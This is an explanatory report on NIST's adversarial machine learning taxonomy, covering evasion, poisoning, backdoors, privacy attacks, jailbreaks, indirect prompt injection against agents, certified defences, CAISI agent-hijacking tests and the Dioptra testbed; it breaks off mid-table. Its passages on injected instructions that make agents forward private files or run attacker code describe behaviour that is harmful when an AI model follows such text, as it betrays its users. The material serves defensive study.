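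Predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a program that reads road signs, sorts inputs into categories or estimates a number. Some attacks work against both predictive and generative AI. A generative model can also do predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

An attack's stage is either training, when the model learns from data, or deployment, when people use it. The harm may come later than the attack. For instance, corrupted training data usually does its damage after the model is released.

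Vassilev and colleagues define three attack goals that apply to any AI system and a fourth, misuse enablement, that applies only to generative AI. The table gives invented examples, including some for the hypothetical company's coding model.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Attack on a spam filter | Attack on the coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To stop other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system | The filter blocks so much real mail that its owner switches it off | Customers wait minutes for each answer |
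| Integrity violation | To make the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants | A fraudulent email reaches the inbox | The model suggests insecure code to a hospital's programmers |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information about the training data, the model or the data it can read | The attacker learns that a certain private message was in the training data | The attacker obtains a customer's unpublished code |
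| Misuse enablement | To get around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system | Does not apply | A ransomware gang obtains attack code that the model should refuse to write |

"Privacy" is broader here than in everyday speech because it includes a company's secrets about its own model. Misuse enablement covers only attacks that get around a technical restriction, such as refusal training. If the coding company banned ransomware in its terms of service but did nothing to stop the model from writing it, a gang could misuse the model without attacking it in this sense. The type of harm does not affect the classification, since the same attack might get one model to write malware and another to write hate speech.

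Capabilities are what an attacker can control. Against predictive AI, an attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the training program or the inputs to the trained model. Many attackers can only send queries and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues also list "label limit" as a capability, although it is a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples.

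For generative AI, the attacker capabilities NIST lists are control over training data, control over the model, query access, and "resource control", which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. How a developer releases a model affects which of these capabilities an attacker has. Customers of the coding company's API have query access, but anyone who downloads published weights also has control over their copy of the model.

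An attacker may know everything about the system (white-box), little or nothing (black-box), or something in between (gray-box). White-box attacks are useful for worst-case testing. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the access ordinary users have. The boundaries are not always clear. Someone who downloads a model's weights without seeing its training data would be a gray-box attacker under the strict definition, but Vassilev and colleagues elsewhere describe open-weight models as giving white-box access.

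### Evasion

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model itself alone. Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's answer, d the change to the input and e the largest change the attacker can afford. The attacker looks for a d that meets two conditions:

size of d ≤ e, and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer. The limit e on changes to the input depends on the situation. An altered photograph may have to look unchanged to a person, and altered malware still has to run.

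A simple detector shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose it measures 1,000 features of a file, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 and adds up the results. It labels the file malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious file scores 0.8, and the attacker lowers every feature by 0.1. The score falls by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

The new score is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the detector labels the file harmless. Each feature has barely changed, but all the changes push the score in the same direction. An attacker who could alter only one feature would have to lower it by more than 80 to get the same result. If each feature instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.03.

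If e limits the change to each feature, the attack succeeds here with any e above 0.08. Researchers also measure the size of a change by counting the altered features or by calculating the straight-line distance between the two inputs. The same change has a straight-line distance of about 3.2, so a claim that a model withstands changes up to a certain size means little without the measure used.

Real detectors are harder to fool than this example suggests, because an attacker usually cannot change every feature freely. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods developed for images often produce impossible results when researchers apply them to network traffic or programs. But evasion is not limited to simple detectors. Researchers showed that they could deceive linear spam filters in 2004 and neural networks that classify images about a decade later.

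The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works. Recent attacks without this knowledge, called black-box attacks, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. An attacker can also develop the altered input on a different model and then use it on the target, because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

Researchers have shown that such attacks can make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign and a face-recognition system mistake one person for another. Criminals have used cruder versions. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later said a man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

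Evidence from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, also suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used basic image edits such as cropping and blurring, and there was no sign of the mathematical search methods that most research focuses on. A company that tests only against sophisticated attacks may miss the ones it is most likely to face.

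### Poisoning

Poisoning takes place during training. The attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, and the corruption takes effect when someone later uses the model.

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at almost everything. In research on spam filters, for example, attackers added junk messages full of ordinary words to the training data. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate mail. The model's owner will usually notice such an attack because overall accuracy drops.

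Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for only a few inputs the attacker has chosen. A poisoned malware detector might work normally except that it approves one particular program. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the usual performance figures would not reveal the problem. The attacker can also target every record that shares certain characteristics.

Backdoor poisoning teaches a model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2017 with image classifiers, and others later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker usually has to influence both the training data and the later input that contains the trigger.

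In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters instead of its training data. Much of the research concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own computers and send updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can send harmful updates. A supplier can also poison a model before delivering it to a customer.

Attackers cannot always choose how their examples are labelled. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a shared malware database, but antivirus software may determine its label. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning without control over the labels "clean-label" poisoning. Attackers can use it to reduce a model's availability, to affect its output on particular targets or to plant a backdoor. Clean-label backdoors usually require more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker controls the labels, but they are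 more realistic.

Poisoning is difficult in practice because few outsiders can influence a company's training data. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after users began teaching it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also uploaded many similar samples of a ransomware family to a sharing platform so that the malware service VirusTotal would misclassify the ransomware.

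### Privacy attacks

Most privacy attacks require only query access. Their targets are the training data and the model.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It is possible because a model usually makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, and an attacker already has one person's record. If the model is unusually accurate on that record, the attacker can infer that the person was probably in the training data and therefore has the disease.

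Data reconstruction recovers the content of records. Researchers first showed that they could work out individuals' data from enough published statistics, and later recovered training examples from some neural networks. The US Census Bureau studied this risk in its own data and strengthened the privacy protections for the 2020 census. Some similar attacks, such as model inversion, are less precise and may produce a face that resembles the training images without matching any real photograph.

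Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records that come from one demographic group. This can be damaging even if no individual's record leaks, since a company might consider the composition of its customer base confidential.

In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. AI 800-1 recommends that developers consider this attack alongside model theft. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible and that even obtaining a model with equivalent behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. But researchers have extracted simpler models from several online services and, more recently, one layer of parameters from large language models that companies offer only through an API. Even a partial copy can give an attacker the knowledge needed for stronger attacks of other kinds.

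### Supply-chain attacks on generative AI

One company may collect the data for a generative model, another may train the model and a third may build an application on it. An attacker who corrupts something early in this chain can affect everyone further along.

The amount of training data makes poisoning easier. By one estimate, a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers collect much of their data from the public internet, and some image datasets are only lists of links to other people's websites. An attacker can buy a website whose registration has expired and replace its contents before a developer downloads them. In the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, the report's lead author, Vassilev (2025), said that poisoning around 0.001% of the data is enough to cause failures, which would be 10,000 examples in a dataset of a billion.

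The consequences resemble those for predictive AI. A poisoned model might give a false summary whenever a question mentions a certain company, or suggest insecure code to programmers. An attacker can also publish a complete model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that some backdoors survive further training by another company, even training meant to make the model safer. A business that adapts a downloaded model therefore can't assume it has removed any backdoor the supplier put there.

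### Direct prompting attacks

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and enters the harmful text. If the text is meant to get past restrictions on the model's output, the attack is a jailbreak. For example, a customer might trick a coding model into writing ransomware, and the victims would be the owners of the hospital computers it later locks.

Users can also use direct prompts to extract private information or change data. A business that builds an application usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the business may consider a trade secret. For certain models, researchers recovered more than 60% of these prompts with a small set of fixed questions. If the model can access private documents, a user may be able to obtain passages that the business meant it only to summarize. A user may also be able to change database records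 if the model can run commands on the database.

Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" only for those of these attacks in which the attacker's text competes with instructions from someone the system should trust more, such as the application's designer. The report uses "fine-tuning circumvention" for a user removing a model's refusals by training it further. This requires control over the model and is not a prompting attack.

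### Indirect prompt injection and agents

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, a document or an email, and never uses the system directly. When a user asks the model to summarize a web page containing these instructions, the model may follow them as well. The user is often the victim and may not know anything has happened.

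The weakness arises because language models receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page through the same channel, and can treat information as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name.

An injected instruction can serve several goals:

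- it can make the system unavailable by giving it a slow task or telling it not to use its search tool;
- it can violate integrity by producing a false summary, hiding a source or recommending a fraudulent product;
- it can compromise privacy by making an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker.

Such an attack can also spread. A malicious email could instruct an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, whose assistants might then do the same.

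Some applications answer questions by first looking up relevant passages in a collection of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Corrupting that collection is called "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection. The attacker changes what the model reads during use rather than what it learned in training.

AI agents are open to the same attacks, with more serious consequences. An agent repeatedly prompts a model for an action, carries it out with tools such as a web browser, and returns the results to the model. Each result may contain an attacker's instructions. A malicious page may cause a chatbot to give the user a bad answer. An agent built on the coding model that reads the same page while repairing a hospital's software might run the attacker's code or send patient files to an outside address. In 2025, Vassilev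 and colleagues described research on agent security as still in its early stages.

### The two editions and their corrections

The 2025 edition has six authors. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST, Alina Oprea at Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson at Cisco. These four also wrote the first full edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the U.S. AI Safety Institute joined for the 2025 edition.

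The table shows the main changes between the editions.

| Subject | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal specific to generative AI | Abuse: repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends | Misuse enablement: getting around technical restrictions |
| Attacks by a system's own user | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attacks, which include direct prompt injection |
| Capabilities against generative AI | Control over source code | Control over the model |
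| Model files that run harmful code when opened | A separate section | No section |
| AI agents | A short entry | A separate section |
| Attacks outside the laboratory | No separate sections | Sections on evasion and poisoning |
| Index of attacks | None | A numbered index |

The new definition of misuse excludes some conduct that the old one covered. Using an unrestricted model to write hate speech would have counted as an "abuse violation" in 2024, but it is not an attack under the 2025 definition because the user had no restriction to get around. The category now describes attacks on models more precisely, but it is less useful for counting the harm people do with them. AI 800-1 covers that harm whether or not the model had safeguards.

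The new edition drops the section on unsafe model files for a similar reason. A downloaded file can run malicious code when someone opens it, but this is an ordinary software risk that would exist even if the model inside worked perfectly. Vassilev still warned about such files in his 2025 talk. A security team using only the new edition as a checklist would have to find that advice elsewhere.

NIST presented the index as a way to make communication between practitioners more consistent. Each class of attack has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and some classes appear under more than one goal. Vassilev expects companies to use the numbers in products that check compliance, although following the report is voluntary. The text uses NISTAML.016 for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.017 for attacks that give the model time-consuming tasks, but neither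 number is in the index.

NIST has logged two sets of corrections to the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. On 1 April 2025, it updated the author affiliations and improved the text descriptions of the figures. On 3 June, it reported an error on page x, the first page of the index, and left the correction for a future revision.

That revision does not seem to have appeared. When NIST released the report on 24 March 2025, it said it planned yearly updates. Vassilev's talk referred to the next edition only as "e202X". NIST (2026) still listed the March 2025 edition in slides for a January 2026 workshop. The OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, also still listed that edition after an update on 17 May 2026.

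### A backdoor that works as a jailbreak

Some attacks fit two classes. Suppose the coding company trains its model partly on people's ratings of its answers, and an attacker corrupts some of those ratings. The finished model refuses to write ransomware unless the request contains a secret phrase. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under data poisoning but also call the phrase a universal jailbreak.

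| Characteristic | Planting the phrase | Using the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Generative | Generative |
| Stage | Training | Deployment |
| Goal | Misuse enablement | Misuse enablement |
| Capability | Control over some training data | Query access |
| Knowledge | How the company collects ratings | The phrase |
| Class | Backdoor poisoning | Jailbreak |

The five characteristics describe the attack well if an analyst applies them to each step separately. The index is less helpful because it lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not under misuse, where the only entry is prompt injection. Someone who looked up the attack by its goal would therefore find only the prompt injection part.

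How the company classifies the incident could affect its response. If its security team recorded only a jailbreak, it might block the phrase but leave the corrupted ratings in place for the next model. If the team recorded only the poisoning, it might start a long investigation of the training data while customers who knew the phrase kept using it. Different people may also carry out the steps, since whoever planted the phrase could sell it to a gang that knows nothing about the training. The company should record both classes and link them as one incident, so that it deals with both problems without counting the attack twice.

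## Why NIST says defences carry no general guarantee

NIST AI 100-2 describes defences, which it calls mitigations, for each class of attack, but presents none of them as complete. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. As a result, developers adopt many defences "because they appear to work in practice", and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

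NIST's conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that no known defence is complete, which could change if someone invents a better one. The second is that some limits are proven. These hold however good the engineering becomes, but only under the assumptions of the proofs. The third is that defences are hard to evaluate, so one may look strong only because nobody has attacked it properly.

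Vassilev and colleagues write that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions", which is weaker than saying that they are impossible. They still consider testing useful, because it can block many routes of attack and make an attack require more effort or skill than most attackers have. But they suggest that organizations that develop models with dangerous abilities, or trust models with important decisions, may need more than adversarial testing. They do not recommend how much risk to accept.

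NIST took the same position when it announced the January 2024 edition, acknowledging that existing defences were "incomplete at best". Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that Vassilev again pointed to theoretical limits on current defences when the new edition came out.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training defends against evasion by adding altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. The developer generates new ones as the model improves. Stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model, but generating them takes a lot of computation.

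Adversarial training also usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues give no general figure for this loss, but an invented malware detector shows how it can arise. One feature of a file is hard to change and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Hundreds of smaller clues raise the detector's accuracy to 98%, but an attacker can easily change them, and accuracy then falls to 20%. Adversarial training teaches the detector to ignore the smaller clues, so it scores 90% on both ordinary and altered files.

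The developer has given up 8 percentage points on ordinary files to gain 70 on altered ones. If a is the share of files that attackers have altered, the two detectors are equally accurate when

98(1 − a) + 20a = 90

This gives a break-even share of about 10%. Below it, adversarial training lowers overall accuracy, though it may still be worthwhile if a missed attack does more damage than an ordinary error. It can also make a model less fair, for example if the lost accuracy falls mainly on one group of people. Because the model has learned only from the attacks its developer tried, the method does not prove that a different attack will fail.

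### Randomized smoothing

Certified defences come with proofs, so they seem to contradict NIST's conclusion. The best-known certified defence against evasion attacks is randomized smoothing. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If someone alters the input slightly, the new set of noisy copies overlaps so much with the old one that the most common answer cannot change.

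The proof gives a certified radius R, the distance within which no alteration can change the answer:

R = (s/2)(q(pA) − q(pB))

Here s is the noise level (its standard deviation), pA is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The function q is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so q(0.99) is about 2.33 and q(0.01) about −2.33. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

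R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

This guarantee is real but narrow, because it applies only within the radius, measured as straight-line distance. The altered file in the earlier malware example, at a distance of about 3.2, is well outside it. An attacker who changed all 1,000 of the file's features equally would have to change each by less than 0.037 to stay inside.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, the same radius allows every value to change by about 0.003, which nobody would see. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of about 1.7, which exceeds the radius, so a certificate of this size could not cover stickers on a road sign.

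The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can certify a wrong answer. Many inputs get a small radius or none, because the model's answers to the noisy copies are too divided. More noise doesn't always enlarge the radius. If doubling s to 1 lowers pA to 0.8 and raises pB to 0.2, the radius shrinks to about 0.84. The developer estimates these probabilities from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

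Formal verification uses mathematical logic to check whether any permitted change to an input could alter a network's answer. Vassilev and colleagues see great potential in it, but it takes a lot of computation, is hard to apply to large models and supports only some operations. In aviation and cryptography, which have used formal methods for much longer, organizations apply them mainly where regulations require it.

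Both methods need a precise definition of the changes an attacker may make. This is possible for pixel values but much harder for a request to a chatbot, because someone can rewrite every word and keep the meaning.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation can reveal about any one record. Let A be a training method, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. The method has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such choice,

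P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including a person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e, or about 2.72. If a result has a 10% chance without a patient's record, it has at most a 27% chance with it. Setting ε = 1 still permits a substantial leak, because an attacker who starts out 50% confident that the patient is in the data can become up to 73% confident.

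The guarantee weakens when several records concern the same person or family. With ε = 1 and five such records, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. The guarantee also weakens with each separate calculation on the same data, because the ε values add together.

Developers usually obtain differential privacy by adding noise during training, which tends to reduce accuracy, so they often choose large values of the privacy parameter ε. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which corresponds to a factor of about 330 million, so the bound on its own guarantees very little. The actual leak may be far smaller, because the bound covers the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing as well. An auditor can add distinctive invented records to the training data and check whether the finished model reveals them, though a model that passes this test may still leak data.

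Differential privacy protects against membership inference and data reconstruction, which target individual records. It gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the data, not the model. Several studies also found that it did not stop attackers from learning facts about whole groups in the data.

Differential privacy can also limit poisoning, because one false record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. But with ε = 1, ten false records raise that limit to about 22,000.

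### Cleaning the training data

Data cleaning, or sanitization, aims to remove poisoned examples before training. A developer can look for examples that differ from the rest, or leave out any example that makes the model less accurate. These methods work best when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data. A careful attacker uses fewer examples or makes them look ordinary. Researchers found two of the methods ineffective against some backdoors in malware detectors.

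The publisher of a dataset collected from the web can also publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the files change. A developer who checks the hashes will notice if an attacker has replaced the contents of an expired website, but not if the data was already poisoned when the publisher calculated them.

Some poisoning defences are certified. One splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 101 models label a file malicious and 31 label it harmless. Each record an attacker adds goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 changes the file is still labelled malicious, by 51 votes to 50, but a twentieth could reverse the result. The certificate therefore covers 19 added records, far fewer than the 10,000 that Vassilev considers enough to cause failures in a dataset of a billion. Each model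 also learns from only about 1% of the data, which can reduce its accuracy.

Vassilev and colleagues call such results encouraging but say researchers still have to extend them to more complex models and more general kinds of data. Applying them to very large language models is a separate problem.

A company that downloads a finished model cannot clean the training data, because it does not have that data. It can inspect the model for backdoors, but many inspection methods assume that the trigger has a fixed form. A more general method requires training thousands of models for comparison.

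### Refusal training, filters and system design

Refusal training makes misuse harder, but Vassilev and colleagues report that current models remain "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection. The misuse guidance also describes safeguards as brittle.

A filter adds less protection when it fails in the same cases as the model. Suppose 10% of harmful requests get past the coding model's refusal training and a filter misses 10% of harmful requests in general. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get through both, but if the filter misses half of the requests that got past the model, 5% do. Vassilev and colleagues warn of such correlated failures, which are a particular danger when the filter is itself a language model.

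Developers can defend against indirect prompt injection by marking outside text as untrusted or training the model to prioritise its developer's instructions. These measures also depend on the model behaving as intended.

A more cautious approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and to limit the damage it can do when that happens. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model exchange information with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface.

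For example, the coding company could build its hospital agent from two models. The first reads web pages but has no access to files or tools, and ordinary software accepts only a version number from it. The second model can change the hospital's programs but never sees the pages. A malicious page might still cause the first model to return the wrong version number, and the agent might then install a faulty update. But the page could not pass on an instruction to send patient files to an outside address, because the software would reject it.

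This protection can work even if the model doesn't resist the attack, so it is in some ways more reliable than refusal training or a filter. But it requires the surrounding software to work correctly, and it makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can receive only version numbers cannot follow a page of repair instructions.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Vassilev and colleagues cite two theoretical results in their discussion of risk management. They summarise one, which concerns refusal training, as showing that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. The source appears to be *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), whose result has more conditions than their summary includes.

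Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The badly behaved part starts with a small weight a. They assume that text typical of the bad part is distinguishable from text typical of the good part by at least a fixed amount, b, per sentence on average. A prompt made of such text shifts the model towards the bad part. In simplified form, after n sentences the odds of the bad part are

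a/(1 − a) × e^(bn)

With b = 1 and a = 0.001, 12 sentences raise the bad part's weight above 99%. If further training reduces a to one in a million, it takes 19 sentences, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only seven. These figures are invented, but Wolf and colleagues tested parts of their theory on the LLaMA family of models and produced prompts that caused misbehaviour.

If its assumptions hold, the result shows that training cannot guarantee against a behaviour that it makes rare but does not remove. The result does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely, though that would be hard to verify. It also does not show that an attack will succeed against a separate filter, a limit on prompt length or a company that closes suspicious accounts.

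The other result concerns filters that judge the meaning of a model's output. It matches a result in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which makes two arguments. The first uses Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A filter therefore cannot reliably recognize every harmful program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but checking what programs do is still difficult in practice.

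Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. It rests on three assumptions: the model can apply any reversible transformation a user asks for, the user may know how to reverse it, and a transformed harmful text is still harmful if the reader can recover the original. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful text in disguise. A filter that has only the output, and not the method for reversing the transformation, can therefore be sure of catching every harmful text only by blocking everything.

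This rules out a perfect filter of that kind but does not show how often a real one fails. Models make mistakes when they transform text, although tools can make them more reliable. A company could also restrict a model to a fixed list of approved answers, but this would make it much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem and using access controls and monitoring.

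Vassilev and colleagues also report several narrower results, three of which the table sets out.

| Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting altered inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly | Detection as an easy substitute for a robust model | A detector, if someone can solve the equally hard classification problem |
| Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution is impossible in some cases where the two kinds overlap | A detector that works for every kind of input | Detection where the two kinds are separate |
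| Without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data | A method that finds every backdoor | Finding a backdoor that is the strongest feature in the data |

The last row shows how much an assumption can matter. The same researchers who found backdoors indistinguishable in general also developed a detection method with theoretical guarantees that hold when the backdoor is the strongest feature. The guarantees do not cover weaker backdoors.

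Vassilev and colleagues also mention impossibility results for robust watermarks and for some attacks that poison a whole group of records. None of these results shows that every defence against every attack must fail.

### Why a good test result may not last

Researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them only against weak attacks, and others have then defeated them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods of detecting altered inputs and another that overcame 13 defences. They advise the inventors of a defence to try seriously to break it with attacks designed for it. This takes time, and a researcher who hopes to publish a success has little incentive to do it well.

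Results are also hard to compare because studies use different assumptions and methods, and because defences have several effects. Suppose one defence leaves a model 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and 40% accurate under attack, while another leaves it 90% accurate on ordinary inputs and 55% accurate under attack. Neither is better in general, so a company would have to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for protection. It should also measure each defence's effects on fairness and cost.

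### Hijacking tests of 2025 and 2026

NIST's own tests of AI agents illustrate the problem. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, published them in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each test, an agent had a legitimate task, such as handling email, and encountered data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

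The agent used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was one of the models that had done best against known attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems. Anyone who relied on the 11% figure would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

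Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attack tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, almost all attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because the harm also varies. One task was to send a harmless email, while another was to steal and delete a user's files and demand a ransom.

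A later competition covered more models and involved many more attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Dziemian (2026), writing in March for the security company Gray Swan, which organized the competition, reports 464 people and more than 272,000 attempts. The competition also examined whether attackers could hijack an agent without its user noticing, which matters for companies that rely on users to catch mistakes.

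"At least once" is a demanding standard because each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average, and a single failure counts the same as thousands. CAISI found that resistance to attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. A company choosing a model for an agent can therefore reduce its risk considerably by comparing how often attacks succeeded against each one, even though no model resisted every attack.

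Newer safeguards have reduced the problem but not removed it. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and CAISI describes leading models in general as increasingly robust to attacks that evaluators already know. The competition shows that determined people could still find new attacks. Its results date from March 2026 and do not cover safeguards introduced since.

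Even a very low failure rate can matter at scale. If a hospital group's email agent received a million malicious messages a year and followed the instructions in one of every 20,000, attackers would hijack it about 50 times a year.

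## Dioptra, the software for testing models under attack

Dioptra is NIST's free platform for testing attacks and defences. Users provide the computer, the model and the data. Defences are hard to judge partly because researchers test them under different conditions and then cannot compare the results, and Dioptra addresses this problem.

### Origin and releases

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that works with companies on practical security problems, built Dioptra. NIST's *Motivation*, a page of the software's documentation, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, models and datasets. Testing 10 attacks against 10 defences on five kinds of model and four datasets would take 2,000 runs. If each run took half an hour, one computer would need about six weeks. Dioptra lets a researcher change one element without rewriting the rest and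 keep all the results in one place, though it does not reduce the number of combinations.

The project has existed since at least 2021, when Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues described it in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* as a testbed for security evaluations in which researchers could swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. Harold Booth of NIST, also the first author of SP 800-218A, is still the project's contact. NIST's record of the software, *Dioptra Test Platform*, lists 15 authors, four at NIST and 11 at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

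During the trial period, NIST warned that the software lacked the security features a large organization would need. Version 1.0.0, which NIST released in July 2024, added user accounts, a web interface and provenance tracking, according to SC Media. Provenance tracking records every element of an experiment so that others can check or repeat it.

Version 1.1.0 followed on 19 February 2026 (PyPI, 2026). Users of version 1.0.0 had to build the software's containers, which are packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run. NIST now offers ready-made containers, which makes installation easier. But NIST's *Dioptra*, the description that accompanies version 1.1.0, still lists access controls as "coming soon", as they were in 2024. Users have to log in, but a company that puts confidential models on a shared installation should check what each user can see.

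### How a run works

Users control Dioptra through a web page or a Python program. Both send requests to the same API, which passes the work to other parts of the system. NIST's *Architecture Overview* describes a design that can run on one laptop or across several machines, although a laptop would be slow for most experiments.

The testing code is in plugins, which are collections of Python files. A task is a function in a plugin that Dioptra can call. One task might load images, another might train a classifier, and another might alter the images to make the classifier mislabel them. Users add models, attacks and defences as tasks, or as files that tasks read and save, because Dioptra has no special component for any of them.

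An entrypoint joins tasks into a sequence, which the user writes in YAML, a plain text format for settings. The user also lists the values to choose at the start of each run, such as the strength of an attack. NIST's *Entrypoints* explains that an entrypoint can also accept files from an earlier run, so a model trained once can go through many tests. Before anything runs, Dioptra checks that each task will receive the type of data it expects, and reports a mismatch if, for example, the user connects a table of numbers where a task needs a trained model. This check would not catch a user testing a model on its own training images, which would make its accuracy look too high, because training and test images are the same type of data.

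An experiment groups the entrypoints for one study. Each run of an entrypoint within an experiment is a job. When the user submits a job, Dioptra puts it in a queue, and a worker runs it. According to NIST's *Queues and Workers*, several workers can serve the same queue. Four workers on four similar machines could finish the 2,000 runs in about ten days instead of six weeks.

Workers save numerical results, known in Dioptra as metrics, and files such as trained models, known as artifacts. A researcher can retrieve the metrics for all the jobs in an experiment together.

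Dioptra also saves snapshots of the plugins, entrypoints and other resources behind each job. If a colleague later improves an attack, the researcher can still see which version produced an old result. Rerunning the job may still give a different result, though. Many attacks begin from random changes, so the user also has to fix the random seed, and someone might have replaced the images in a folder outside Dioptra without changing the job's settings.

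### A worked experiment

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* outlines an experiment on attacks against image models but gives no results, so this example and its figures are invented. A carmaker wants to test a classifier that reads road signs. The carmaker has 2,000 test images that were not used to train the classifier.

The evasion attack can change each brightness value in an image by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would hardly notice. The defence smooths each image slightly before the classifier processes it, to try to remove the attacker's changes.

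The carmaker's engineers write the tasks in Python, register them in plugins and build three entrypoints.

| Entrypoint | Values chosen for each run | Files from earlier jobs | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
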